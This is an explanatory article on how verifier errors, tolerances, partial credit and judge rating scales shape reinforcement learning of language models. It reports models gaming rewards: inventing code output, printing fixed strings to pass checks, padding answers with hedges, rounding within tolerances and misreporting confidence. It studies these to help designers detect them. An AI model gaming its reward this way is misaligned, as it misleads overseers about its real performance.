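Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tests verifiers before training by fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. Ray built a deliberately loose checker for simple arithmetic, added one safeguard at a time, and counted how many of 120 wrong responses each version accepted:

| Checker | Wrong responses accepted |
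|---|---|
| Takes the first number in the response | 100 |
| Requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also applies a tight numeric check | 0 |

The loose tolerance accounted for all 28 errors that remained after the other safeguards. Because Ray planted the weaknesses, the counts show which safeguard removes which error, but they don't measure how common the errors are in real checkers.

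Ray warns that a stricter checker is not always better, because it may accept fewer valid formats. In a test on 100 responses, math-verify accepted 10 of the 60 wrong ones, while a stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none. The stricter checker could read only 76 of the responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. It missed no right answers in this test, since both checkers accepted all 40, but Xin's audit shows that unreadable formats can cause a checker to miss them. The three-stage checker, which also uses SymPy, returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, though it accepted every one it could process.

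### Random errors and repeatable ones

How much such errors affect training depends on whether the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, at random. A right answer then gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still get more reward, so training moves towards them more slowly.

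This gap, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO as a competition between good and bad solutions. In its theory, a model learns if the index is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative, while the size of the index affects only the speed. Experiments on Python problems with artificial errors showed the predicted change of direction at zero. Slower learning can still produce a worse model if training stops on schedule. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in these experiments scored 14.6 to 16.0 with an index of 0.3, compared with 20.8 without errors.

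The errors from a tolerance are systematic: they depend on what the model writes. In the multiplication example, suppose the model starts by rounding in 10% of its attempts. The checker then accepts every right answer and about 17% of wrong ones, for an index of 0.83, which looks excellent. Once the model always rounds, the checker accepts 80% of wrong answers. The index stays positive throughout, but accuracy falls almost to zero. The theory of random errors compares right answers with wrong ones, but the model in the example chooses between methods, and rounding passes more often even though it is never quite right.

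### Training with a numeric tolerance

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this directly. They trained two open models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO and verifiers with different built-in errors. They then measured accuracy on 500 new questions with an exact checker:

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
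|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Even with the 10% tolerance, the models improved a good deal from their starting points of 21% and 16%, presumably because getting close requires most of the same arithmetic. But by about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was inside the tolerance, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, the advantages were zero, and learning stalled. The keyword did far more damage because it was typical of program code. The models learned to write code they could not run and to make up its output, which displaced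 the arithmetic they already knew.

A tolerance of 10% is much looser than real checkers use. However, Egashira and colleagues also trained a model that already followed instructions well and could often get close to the right answer. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, 0.01%, where it stopped improving. Xin's three-stage checker uses the same 0.01% tolerance.

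The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. Keeping only the half of the accepted range above the true answer, or only the half below it, made the verifier accept fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models were worse, especially OLMo3-7B. A likely reason is that a model with imprecise arithmetic is safest aiming at the middle of the accepted range, which is the true answer when the range is two-sided but 5% away from it when the range is one-sided.

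Systematic rejections did less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to reply in Chinese, and its accuracy rose after a delay.

### Two accounts of robustness

Other experiments suggest that RLVR tolerates bad verifiers well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. They randomly reversed all the test results for some groups of samples, with a new draw each time. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average validation reward stayed within one point of normal training, and at 30% within about two, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage, so at a 20% rate the average advantage keeps its sign and is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal size. Plesner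 and colleagues note that they did not test verifiers with persistent blind spots.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied such blind spots in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set (about 105 per task). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse on held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. About half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were truly wrong, so the effect wasn't small just because the extra tests were faulty. The share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

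Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict disappears once random errors are separated from errors a model can learn to trigger. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. In one exception, from a study they cite, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were randomly flipped, although Youden's index was still 0.4. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

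A model could in principle trigger the errors in Zhang's tests every time, yet they did little harm. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*, based on a tiny network that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16.0% on average, and true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. The share still fell in five of those ten runs, but at a higher learning rate it rose in all ten, by an average of 60 percentage points.

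The verifier accepted equally many wrong answers in both cases. The difference arises because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. When the verifier rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the network becomes less likely to give that answer on others, and when the verifier accepts it, the network becomes more likely to do so. A gap in the tests for one Python task is like a wrong answer that passes on a single problem. A numeric tolerance is closer to the case where the same wrong answer passes on many problems, because rounding works on almost every question. This is only an analogy, but it fits both Zhang's results and those of Egashira and colleagues.

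### Effort near the pass mark

A pass mark also changes where extra effort raises the reward most. Suppose the pass mark in a school test is 60, and each pupil's score varies around an expected value with a standard deviation of 5 points. Teaching that adds 2 points raises the chance of passing from 50% to 66% for a pupil with an expected score of 60. For pupils with expected scores of 40 or 80, it raises the chance by less than 0.02 percentage points. If a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, the school gains most by concentrating on pupils near the mark.

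Schools appear to have done this. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard, and Chicago had introduced a similar scheme in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that after each reform, reading and mathematics scores in Chicago rose noticeably among mid-range pupils but not among the weakest. The standard varied between grades and years, and their results suggest that changing it shifted teachers' attention to pupils near the new mark. A general improvement in teaching would not explain that shift. Their slides quote a press report in which staff were told to cross off the pupils who would never pass, then those who would pass if tested the next day, and work with the rest.

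All-or-nothing rewards have a similar effect in GRPO, though no one decides to neglect a problem. If every sample in a group passes or every sample fails, all their advantages are zero. With eight samples per group, 99% of groups have mixed results when the model solves the problem half the time, but only 8% do when its success rate is 1% or 99%. Skipping solved problems does little harm, but the hardest problems also have almost no effect on training.

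### All-or-nothing and partial credit

The obvious remedy is to pay for the share of tests passed, but this can change which program is best. Suppose a short program ignores unusual inputs and passes eight of ten tests. The model writes it without mistakes 90% of the time. A full program passes all ten, but the model gets it right only 70% of the time. If faulty versions earn nothing, the expected rewards are:

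| Reward | Short program | Full program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing all ten tests | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 for passing at least eight | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Only the strictest reward favours the full program.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit on programming problems, keeping everything else the same for 768 training steps. These are the percentages of test problems solved in one attempt, and in at least one of sixteen:

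| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, partial credit | Sixteen attempts, all-or-nothing | Sixteen attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

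Partial credit sped up early learning for the first model under GRPO, but the advantage faded. With sixteen attempts, partial credit was about two points behind in every comparison. It did provide more information, since 78% of the groups with unequal rewards contained at least three different values. But the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. A brute-force program can pass most tests and still need a complete rewrite, and a good program with one small slip can fail most of them.

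Partial credit can also stop a model from reaching full solutions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the same formula that explains why models keep reusing a few confidence values. The push towards an output is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose a model writes a half-right program 50% of the time and a fully right one 1% of the time. With half credit, the average reward is 0.26, so the push is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 towards the half-right program and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.007 towards the right one. Without partial credit, only the right program gains. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that half-right outputs can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, so scoring them as failures can help.

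A small reward for trying can be worse still. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a reward of 0.2 to a program that ran without crashing but produced wrong output, and 1 to a program that passed every test. If an honest attempt passes 5% of the time and crashes 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.18, less than the 0.2 for any program that merely runs. The trained models often wrote programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string, and their programs passed all the tests less often than a comparison model's.

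A model can learn from a strict pass mark only if it sometimes passes. If 1% of attempts are fully right, only 15% of groups of sixteen contain at least one such attempt, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore tried partial credit for the first third of training and all-or-nothing rewards after that. The first model in the table then scored 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with sixteen, almost exactly the same as with all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

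## Rating scales in judges and reward models

The reward for an essay or a piece of medical advice usually comes from a language model acting as a judge, which typically gives whole-number scores, or from a reward model, which outputs decimals. Finer scores contain more information, but in some experiments they have produced worse models.

### Ties and steps within a group

Suppose GRPO samples four answers to one prompt, and a judge rounds the quality of each to a whole mark out of 10:

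| True quality | Rating | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 6 | −1.18 | −1.41 |
| 6.6 | 7 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 7.4 | 7 | +0.78 | 0 |
| 7.6 | 8 | +1.18 | +1.41 |

Rounding removes the widest gap between neighbouring scores, from 6.6 to 7.4, because both answers get a 7. The gap from 6.4 to 6.6 is a quarter as wide, but it becomes a full point because the scores round to 6 and 7. The difference in advantage between those two answers grows from 0.39 to 1.41.

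If four answers had qualities of 6.6, 6.8, 7.2 and 7.4, rounding would give them all a 7 and the model would learn nothing from the group. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give an idea of how much such groups hinder training. They trained small models on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, choosing prompts that the model seemed to have an even chance of solving, so that fewer groups would have identical rewards. For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on another.

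Dividing by the standard deviation makes crossing a rounding boundary matter most when the other ratings agree. If eight answers have qualities of 6.4, 6.6, 6.7, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.3 and 7.4, rounding gives the first a 6 and the rest a 7, so the first has an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. With exact scores, the first two would have had advantages of −1.63 and −1.01, so rounding makes training reinforce the second-worst answer instead of discouraging it.

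A fine scale can preserve real differences that a coarse one would hide, but the same division can also magnify meaningless differences between fine scores. If four equally good answers score 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4.

### The most likely mark and the average

A language model judge assigns a probability to every possible mark before writing one. Suppose it gives one response a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The most likely mark is 4 for both, but the judge's probabilities favor the first response, whose average mark is 4.45, compared with 3.90 for the second.

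Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *TrustJudge* that two different distributions over marks can have the same most likely mark but different averages, so reporting only the most likely mark can lose information. Reporting only the average can too, since a 4 with probability 1 and an even split between 3 and 5 both average 4. Their scoring method, also called TrustJudge, prompts the judge for a mark out of 100, averages the possible marks weighted by the judge's probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale.

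TrustJudge was tested on 10,800 pairs of responses by checking whether the scores agreed with the same judge's direct comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and ordinary scores out of 5, the scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. TrustJudge lowered this to 14.9%, and averaging alone, still on the 5-point scale, lowered it to 17.1%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging alone made almost no difference (24.4% against 24.0%).

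Part of the improvement may come from breaking ties. The measure counts equal scores as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would remove half of these conflicts. The improvement looks more modest against reference scores that people had reviewed. With the 70B judge, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference than the ordinary mark in 52% of cases on a 5-point scale and 55% on a 100-point scale.

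The averaged scores did produce better training data. Wang and colleagues used the judge's scores to choose preferred responses for direct preference optimisation, then measured how often the trained model beat a standard opponent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate was 24.2% with averaged marks out of 100 and 20.9% with plain marks out of 5. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 18.8% against 15.1%. (The paper's text gives a gain of 16.21 points for Llama, but that is the gain over the model before preference training.)

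Many systems sample a rating instead of taking the most likely one. This preserves the average over many samples, much as random rounding does, but makes any single rating noisy. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judges rate each response ten times. Depending on the judge, individual ratings matched the most common one only about 40% to 80% of the time. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities, removes this sampling noise without repeated calls. In their tests, this method matched or beat ordinary ratings out of 10 at picking the better of two responses, by up to five percentage points on average. It failed with Prometheus, a model trained for judging, which did not follow the prompt the method needs.

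### The same judgement on thirteen scales

Averaging helps only if the judge's marks mean something stable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the responses, criteria and judge the same and changed only the range of allowed scores. These are some of the average scores that GPT-5-mini gave, converted to a range from 0 to 100:

| Scale | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
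|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 70.7 | 83.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 69.7 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 68.7 | 82.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 67.8 | 77.2 |

Changing the scale moved individual responses' scores by different amounts. A uniform shift would have left GRPO's advantages unchanged. Across the twelve other scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale. Rounding to the nearest whole mark out of 5 can move a score by at most 10 points, so it can't explain these cases. Some of the movement may be the variation from one rating to the next that Girrbach and colleagues measured.

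Kim and colleagues traced the largest shifts to the judge's overuse of certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of responses a 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0 to 5 scale, it gave 78.9% of the same responses full marks. The judge apparently treated 7.0, the nearest round number, as the top mark instead of 7.2.

Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response made its scores move less, especially where answers were clearly right or wrong. For one set of mathematics problems, the instruction cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

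Judges varied widely in how much the scale affected their scores. When the scale changed from 0 to 5 to the unusual range of 0.74 to 1.48, 5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

A rating scale is coarser than it looks when a judge uses a few marks most of the time. If a judge gives the top mark to 78.9% of responses, two responses picked at random tie at least 62% of the time, however many other marks are available. Capable judges can do this too. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, asked two versions of Gemini to rate 2,046 written descriptions of landings in a simulated spacecraft game from 0 to 10. The stronger version gave a 9 to 731 of them and a 0 to 274, and half of the pairs that Yu compared were ties. It was less accurate than the weaker version at scoring the descriptions but more accurate at ranking them.

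### True or false against marks out of 10

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether finer ratings train better models. A judge scored answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria specific to each question, using either true/false marks or ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO, using both a weaker and a stronger judge for each, and had a larger model grade the results on four test sets.

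Ratings from 0 to 10 gave the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence on its own, since a fair coin lands heads at least ten times in sixteen tosses 23% of the time. The result depended on the judge. The finer ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, by about 0.01 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, but in only three of eight with the weaker judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

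The finer ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and the share of groups with identical rewards in seven. To check accuracy, Zhang and colleagues converted the stronger judge's ratings back to true or false and compared them with a majority vote of three larger models. The converted ratings were less accurate than the judge's direct verdicts in all four settings. The extra distinctions between responses seem to have helped training more than the lower accuracy hurt it. The experiment also understates how coarse a true-or-false reward can be, because its rewards add up several criteria and so already have many possible totals.

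Whether extra marks help depends on whether the judge can use them. The ratings that Girrbach and colleagues collected show this for pairs of responses where GPT-4 had a preference:

| Judge | Agreed, marks 1–5 | Tied, marks 1–5 | Disagreed, marks 1–5 | Agreed, marks 1–10 | Tied, marks 1–10 | Disagreed, marks 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
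| Qwen3 32B | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

On a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one, Llama broke ties on about 15% of the pairs, and roughly three in four of those new choices matched GPT-4's preference. InternLM broke ties on 35% of the pairs, but chose the better and the worse response about equally often. For five of the twelve judges, the longer scale added more disagreements than agreements. A GRPO group scored by such a judge has fewer ties, but the new differences are mostly noise.

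### Scores that separate equally good answers

Reward models produce no ties, and Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that this is a weakness. One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. A popular reward model, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave a slightly higher score than Farah's, −18.8, to Jack Sock, who did not win anything that year.

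Suppose a GRPO group contains four correct names that this model scores at −1.3, −1.7, −15.4 and −19.3. Their advantages are +1.01, +0.96, −0.74 and −1.23, so training makes two correct answers less likely. If the model's preference follows a pattern, such as fame or writing style, a policy can learn it and raise its reward without giving better answers.

The usual test of a reward model asks whether it scores the better of two answers higher, which doesn't detect this problem. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use two measures, both with a tolerance below which a difference in score counts as a tie:

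- *Discriminative ability* is the chance that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than the tolerance.
- *Specificity* is the chance that two equally good answers score within the tolerance of each other.

With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% on the Wimbledon answers and a specificity of 25%.

Their theory assumes that answers fall into distinct levels of quality. The average scores of neighbouring levels differ by s, and each answer's score differs from its level's average by some noise. If the noise is always smaller than s/2, the midpoint between two neighbouring averages completely separates the scores of those levels. A reward of 1 above the midpoint and 0 below it then has perfect discriminative ability and specificity.

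A tolerance on the raw scores can't achieve both. If the noise is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, and the tolerance is a fraction ε of s, then for neighbouring levels

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2 and specificity = ε(2 − ε).

Raising ε improves the second at the expense of the first. Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where it is 5/6.

The position of the threshold matters as much as the noise. If the threshold is a distance zs from a level's average score, with z at most 1/2, two equally good answers from that level fall on different sides of it with probability 1/2 − 2z². This probability is one half when the threshold is at the level's average and drops to zero at the midpoint between levels, where z = 1/2. Rounding to whole numbers puts the thresholds at 6.5, 7.5 and so on, whether or not the levels lie between them.

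Real noise has no strict limit. With normally distributed noise, two levels and a threshold at the midpoint, the formulas in the paper give these results. Raw scores have no tolerance here, so equally good answers never tie:

| Standard deviation of noise | Better answer scores higher, raw scores | Better answer scores higher, threshold | Equally good answers tie, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| s/4 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
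| s/2 | 92.1% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| s | 76.0% | 47.8% | 57.3% |

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the threshold always gives the higher average of the two measures, even when the noise is large. But this result depends on the choice to weight both measures equally. In the last row, the threshold puts the better answer ahead less than half the time, which is a serious drawback if most answers differ in quality. They acknowledge that if quality varies continuously, no two answers are exactly equal and only discriminative ability matters. The argument for coarse rewards is therefore strongest for questions with many equally acceptable answers.

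### Clustering the scores

In practice, nobody knows where the levels are. The algorithm that Viswanathan and colleagues propose, reward clustering, estimates them separately for each group of answers:

1. Score each answer four times, switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units each time. The spread of the four scores is an estimate of the noise.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their true scores are within a distance Δ of each other.
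3. Group the answers so that, within a cluster, this probability is above a cut-off for every pair.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the rank as the reward.

For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 and the cut-off was 0.8. These values were chosen using 13 handwritten prompts. The extra scoring lengthened training by about 15%. Using more than four scores per answer made little difference, so the fixed distance Δ may matter more than the noise estimate. The noise that a policy can exploit is a fixed property of the reward model, and switching off random units may not reveal it.

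On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models tested. For Skywork V1, specificity rose from 42% to 53%, while discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%. For GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, while discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. The benchmark's own measure is stricter and requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. On that measure, clustering lowered Skywork V1's score from 99% to 75% and GRM's from 83% to 35%, because a prompt fails if even one wrong answer shares a cluster with a correct one.

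To test whether a policy would exploit small, irrelevant preferences, researchers trained a reward model on a mixture of comparisons. In 80% of them, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, the responses were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its responses with hedges. For example, it answered a riddle with a casino, "possibly a nightclub". A policy trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

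They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models, using a weak and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model. They tested it on IFEval and on two sets of mathematics problems, the easier GSM8K and the harder MATH. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and not clearly worse in any. These are the average scores on MATH over three runs, where the untrained model scored 47.2%:

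| Reward model | Raw, weak penalty | Clustered, weak penalty | Raw, strong penalty | Clustered, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores seriously harmed the model, but it still left the model below its starting point. With Skywork V2 and a strong penalty, one clustered run broke down and lowered the average to 33.4%. That would count as clearly worse if the standard deviation were not so large, at 28 points. The results are good evidence that clustering protects against a poor reward model, but weaker evidence that it improves on a good one.

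### A four-point scale in training

Graded rewards can reinforce failures, as partial credit does with half-right programs. Suppose a wrong answer gets −1 or −2 depending on how bad it is, and a group has seven answers at −1 and one at −2. The average is −1.125, so the seven wrong answers at −1 have a positive advantage. With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer can never score above the group's average. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 18% of the samples in one early training batch were failures with a positive advantage. Their variant of GRPO, also called CoRPO, prevents this by keeping the baseline at or above a pass mark.

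They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model to rate two solutions to a problem, one right and one wrong. The reward depended on how far the rating of the right solution exceeded that of the wrong one. In one version the model rated each solution from 0 to 10, and in the other it chose from −2, −1, 1 and 2. After training on programming problems, the model gave these results:

| Measure | 0 to 10 | Four-point |
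|---|---|---|
| Programming, average over 16 attempts | 37% | 56% |
| Programming, right at least once in 16 | 85% | 83% |
| Mathematics, average over 16 attempts | 50% | 53% |
| Mathematics, right at least once in 16 | 82% | 82% |

Both models could usually find the right verdict at least once, but on programming the four-point model found it far more reliably. Garg and colleagues suggest that small amounts of partial credit on the finer scale gave the model too weak a signal. Another possibility is that the finer scale made the task harder to learn, because the model in training writes the ratings itself and had 121 possible pairs to choose from instead of 16. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how finely an outside judge should rate.

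### Matching the step to the noise

Most of these findings can be explained by comparing the scale's step size with the judge's noise and with the differences in quality that matter. A good step is larger than the noise, so that equally good answers usually tie, but smaller than the differences that matter, so that better answers usually score higher.

Suppose a judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, and two equally good answers have a true quality of 7. If the judge rounds to whole marks, both answers get a 7 about 82% of the time. If it rounds to tenths, they tie only about 9% of the time, and in the other 91% GRPO trains on a difference that is just noise. But whole marks will often hide a difference of 0.4, so if a difference of that size matters, a step between a tenth and a whole mark would be better.

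Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct test by varying both the judge and the scale. The finer scale helped with the stronger judge, whose noise was presumably smaller, but not with the weaker one. Skywork V1's scores for correct answers to the Wimbledon question differed by up to 18 points, so only a very wide step would make them tie. CoRPO's task depended only on which solution was right, so finer gradations could add little. However, this explanation was made after the results were known, and none of these experiments measured a judge's noise and then chose the step from it.

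As with verifiers, random noise usually does less harm than errors a policy can learn to exploit. Yu proves that if a judge makes random mistakes only between nearly equal outcomes, training on its comparisons still moves the policy in the right direction on average. In the spacecraft game, reversing a quarter of all comparisons at random cut the final score from 262 to 70, while reversing the same share concentrated among near-ties cut it only to 258. A coarser scale is therefore less useful against random noise than against a repeatable preference such as the one for hedging. Asking a judge to rate the same answer several times reveals only the random part of its error.

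When the noise is larger than the differences that matter, no rating step can be both larger than the noise and smaller than those differences. Yu found that rating, ranking and direct comparison were all close to chance on nearly equal landings. Almost every landing early in training is a crash, so a judge that couldn't distinguish slightly better crashes from slightly worse ones gave the policy little to learn from. The policy trained on the judge's rankings landed 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the policy trained on accurate comparisons.

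## Detecting the distortion

If a model only chooses a number from a short list, a designer can work out which numbers the reward favours before training. Tests during and after training need more data and are harder to interpret, but they can catch problems that nobody thought to check for.

### Enumerating the best reports

The computation goes through the possible beliefs one at a time and finds the report with the highest expected reward:

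```
for each belief p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001:
    for each allowed report q:
        value[q] = p * reward(q, right) + (1 - p) * reward(q, wrong)
    top = the highest value[q]
    best = every q with value[q] within 0.000001 of top
    honest = the report that should stand for p
    dishonest[p] = 1 if honest is not in best, otherwise 0
    gain[p] = top - value[honest]

plot best against p
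share of dishonest beliefs = average of dishonest[p]
expected gain from misreporting = average of gain[p]
```

The function `reward` should be the code that will run in training, including its rounding and tie rules, not the formula that the code is supposed to implement.

When the Brier reward is rounded to the nearest tenth and reports are also in tenths, the plot of the best report against belief has three steps, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If honesty were always best, it would have eleven steps along the diagonal. The best report is dishonest for 70% of beliefs, and the average expected gain from misreporting is 0.029. The gain is largest, at 0.09, for a belief just above 0.55, where the honest report of 0.6 earns about 0.71 and a report of 0.5 earns 0.80. If the scorer rounds ties down, the dishonest share rises to 80%. With the exact Brier reward, the dishonest share and the average gain are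 both zero.

Even if misreporting raises the expected score for a large share of beliefs, it may not matter when the gain is tiny, because training may be too noisy to follow the incentive. The share and the average gain both treat all beliefs as equally common. Mitchell and Ferro's hedging rate at Perth was about three times the share of the scale where hedging raised the expected score, so a designer who has a sample of realistic beliefs should average over those instead.

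The test raises a false alarm if the designer defines an honest report too narrowly. With reports in tenths, the log score makes 0.9 the best report for a belief of 0.97, and the code above counts this as dishonest if it defines the honest report as the nearest tenth. This report does no harm if readers know which beliefs 0.9 covers.

There are also distortions that the enumeration misses:

- If the reward ignores the stated confidence, every report ties for best. The dishonest share is then zero, although nothing encourages honesty. Counting the beliefs with several best reports exposes this.
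- A floor like FluSight's affects only beliefs below about 1 in 8,000, which fall between the steps of 0.001. Because expected rewards are straight lines, a program can avoid this by calculating exactly where they cross.
- GRPO can favour overconfidence under a strictly proper reward, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. To detect this, the designer has to simulate groups of samples and compare average advantages instead of average rewards.

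### When the action is a whole answer

No program can list every essay or proof a model might write, but plotting `top` from the enumeration against p can still reveal one problem. If the curve falls anywhere, as it does under the Brier reward alone, a model can sometimes gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer. The plot doesn't show which wrong answers the verifier accepts.

A designer can write test answers of known quality and check whether the verifier ranks them correctly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), using a task where a program can compute the true quality exactly. In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. A model then explains the decision in a few sentences. There are only 124,416 possible feature combinations,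 so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true score is high if the explanation cites all the features in one of these sets and few irrelevant ones.

The experiment used six kinds of explanation, including correct ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with every feature. The main measure was selection error, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half an error. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing all ten features always passes that check, so this verifier preferred the worse explanation in about a fifth of pairs.

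This audit needs no model, but it covers only the faults that someone thought to include. Fuzzing a verifier with generated answers tests more cases, though a policy in training may still find one that neither method tried.

### Logging a reward that training ignores

During training, a designer can log a second reward for every answer, computed either without the rounding or with a stricter check, and not use it in any update. If the training reward rises while the second reward falls, the model is probably exploiting the difference between them.

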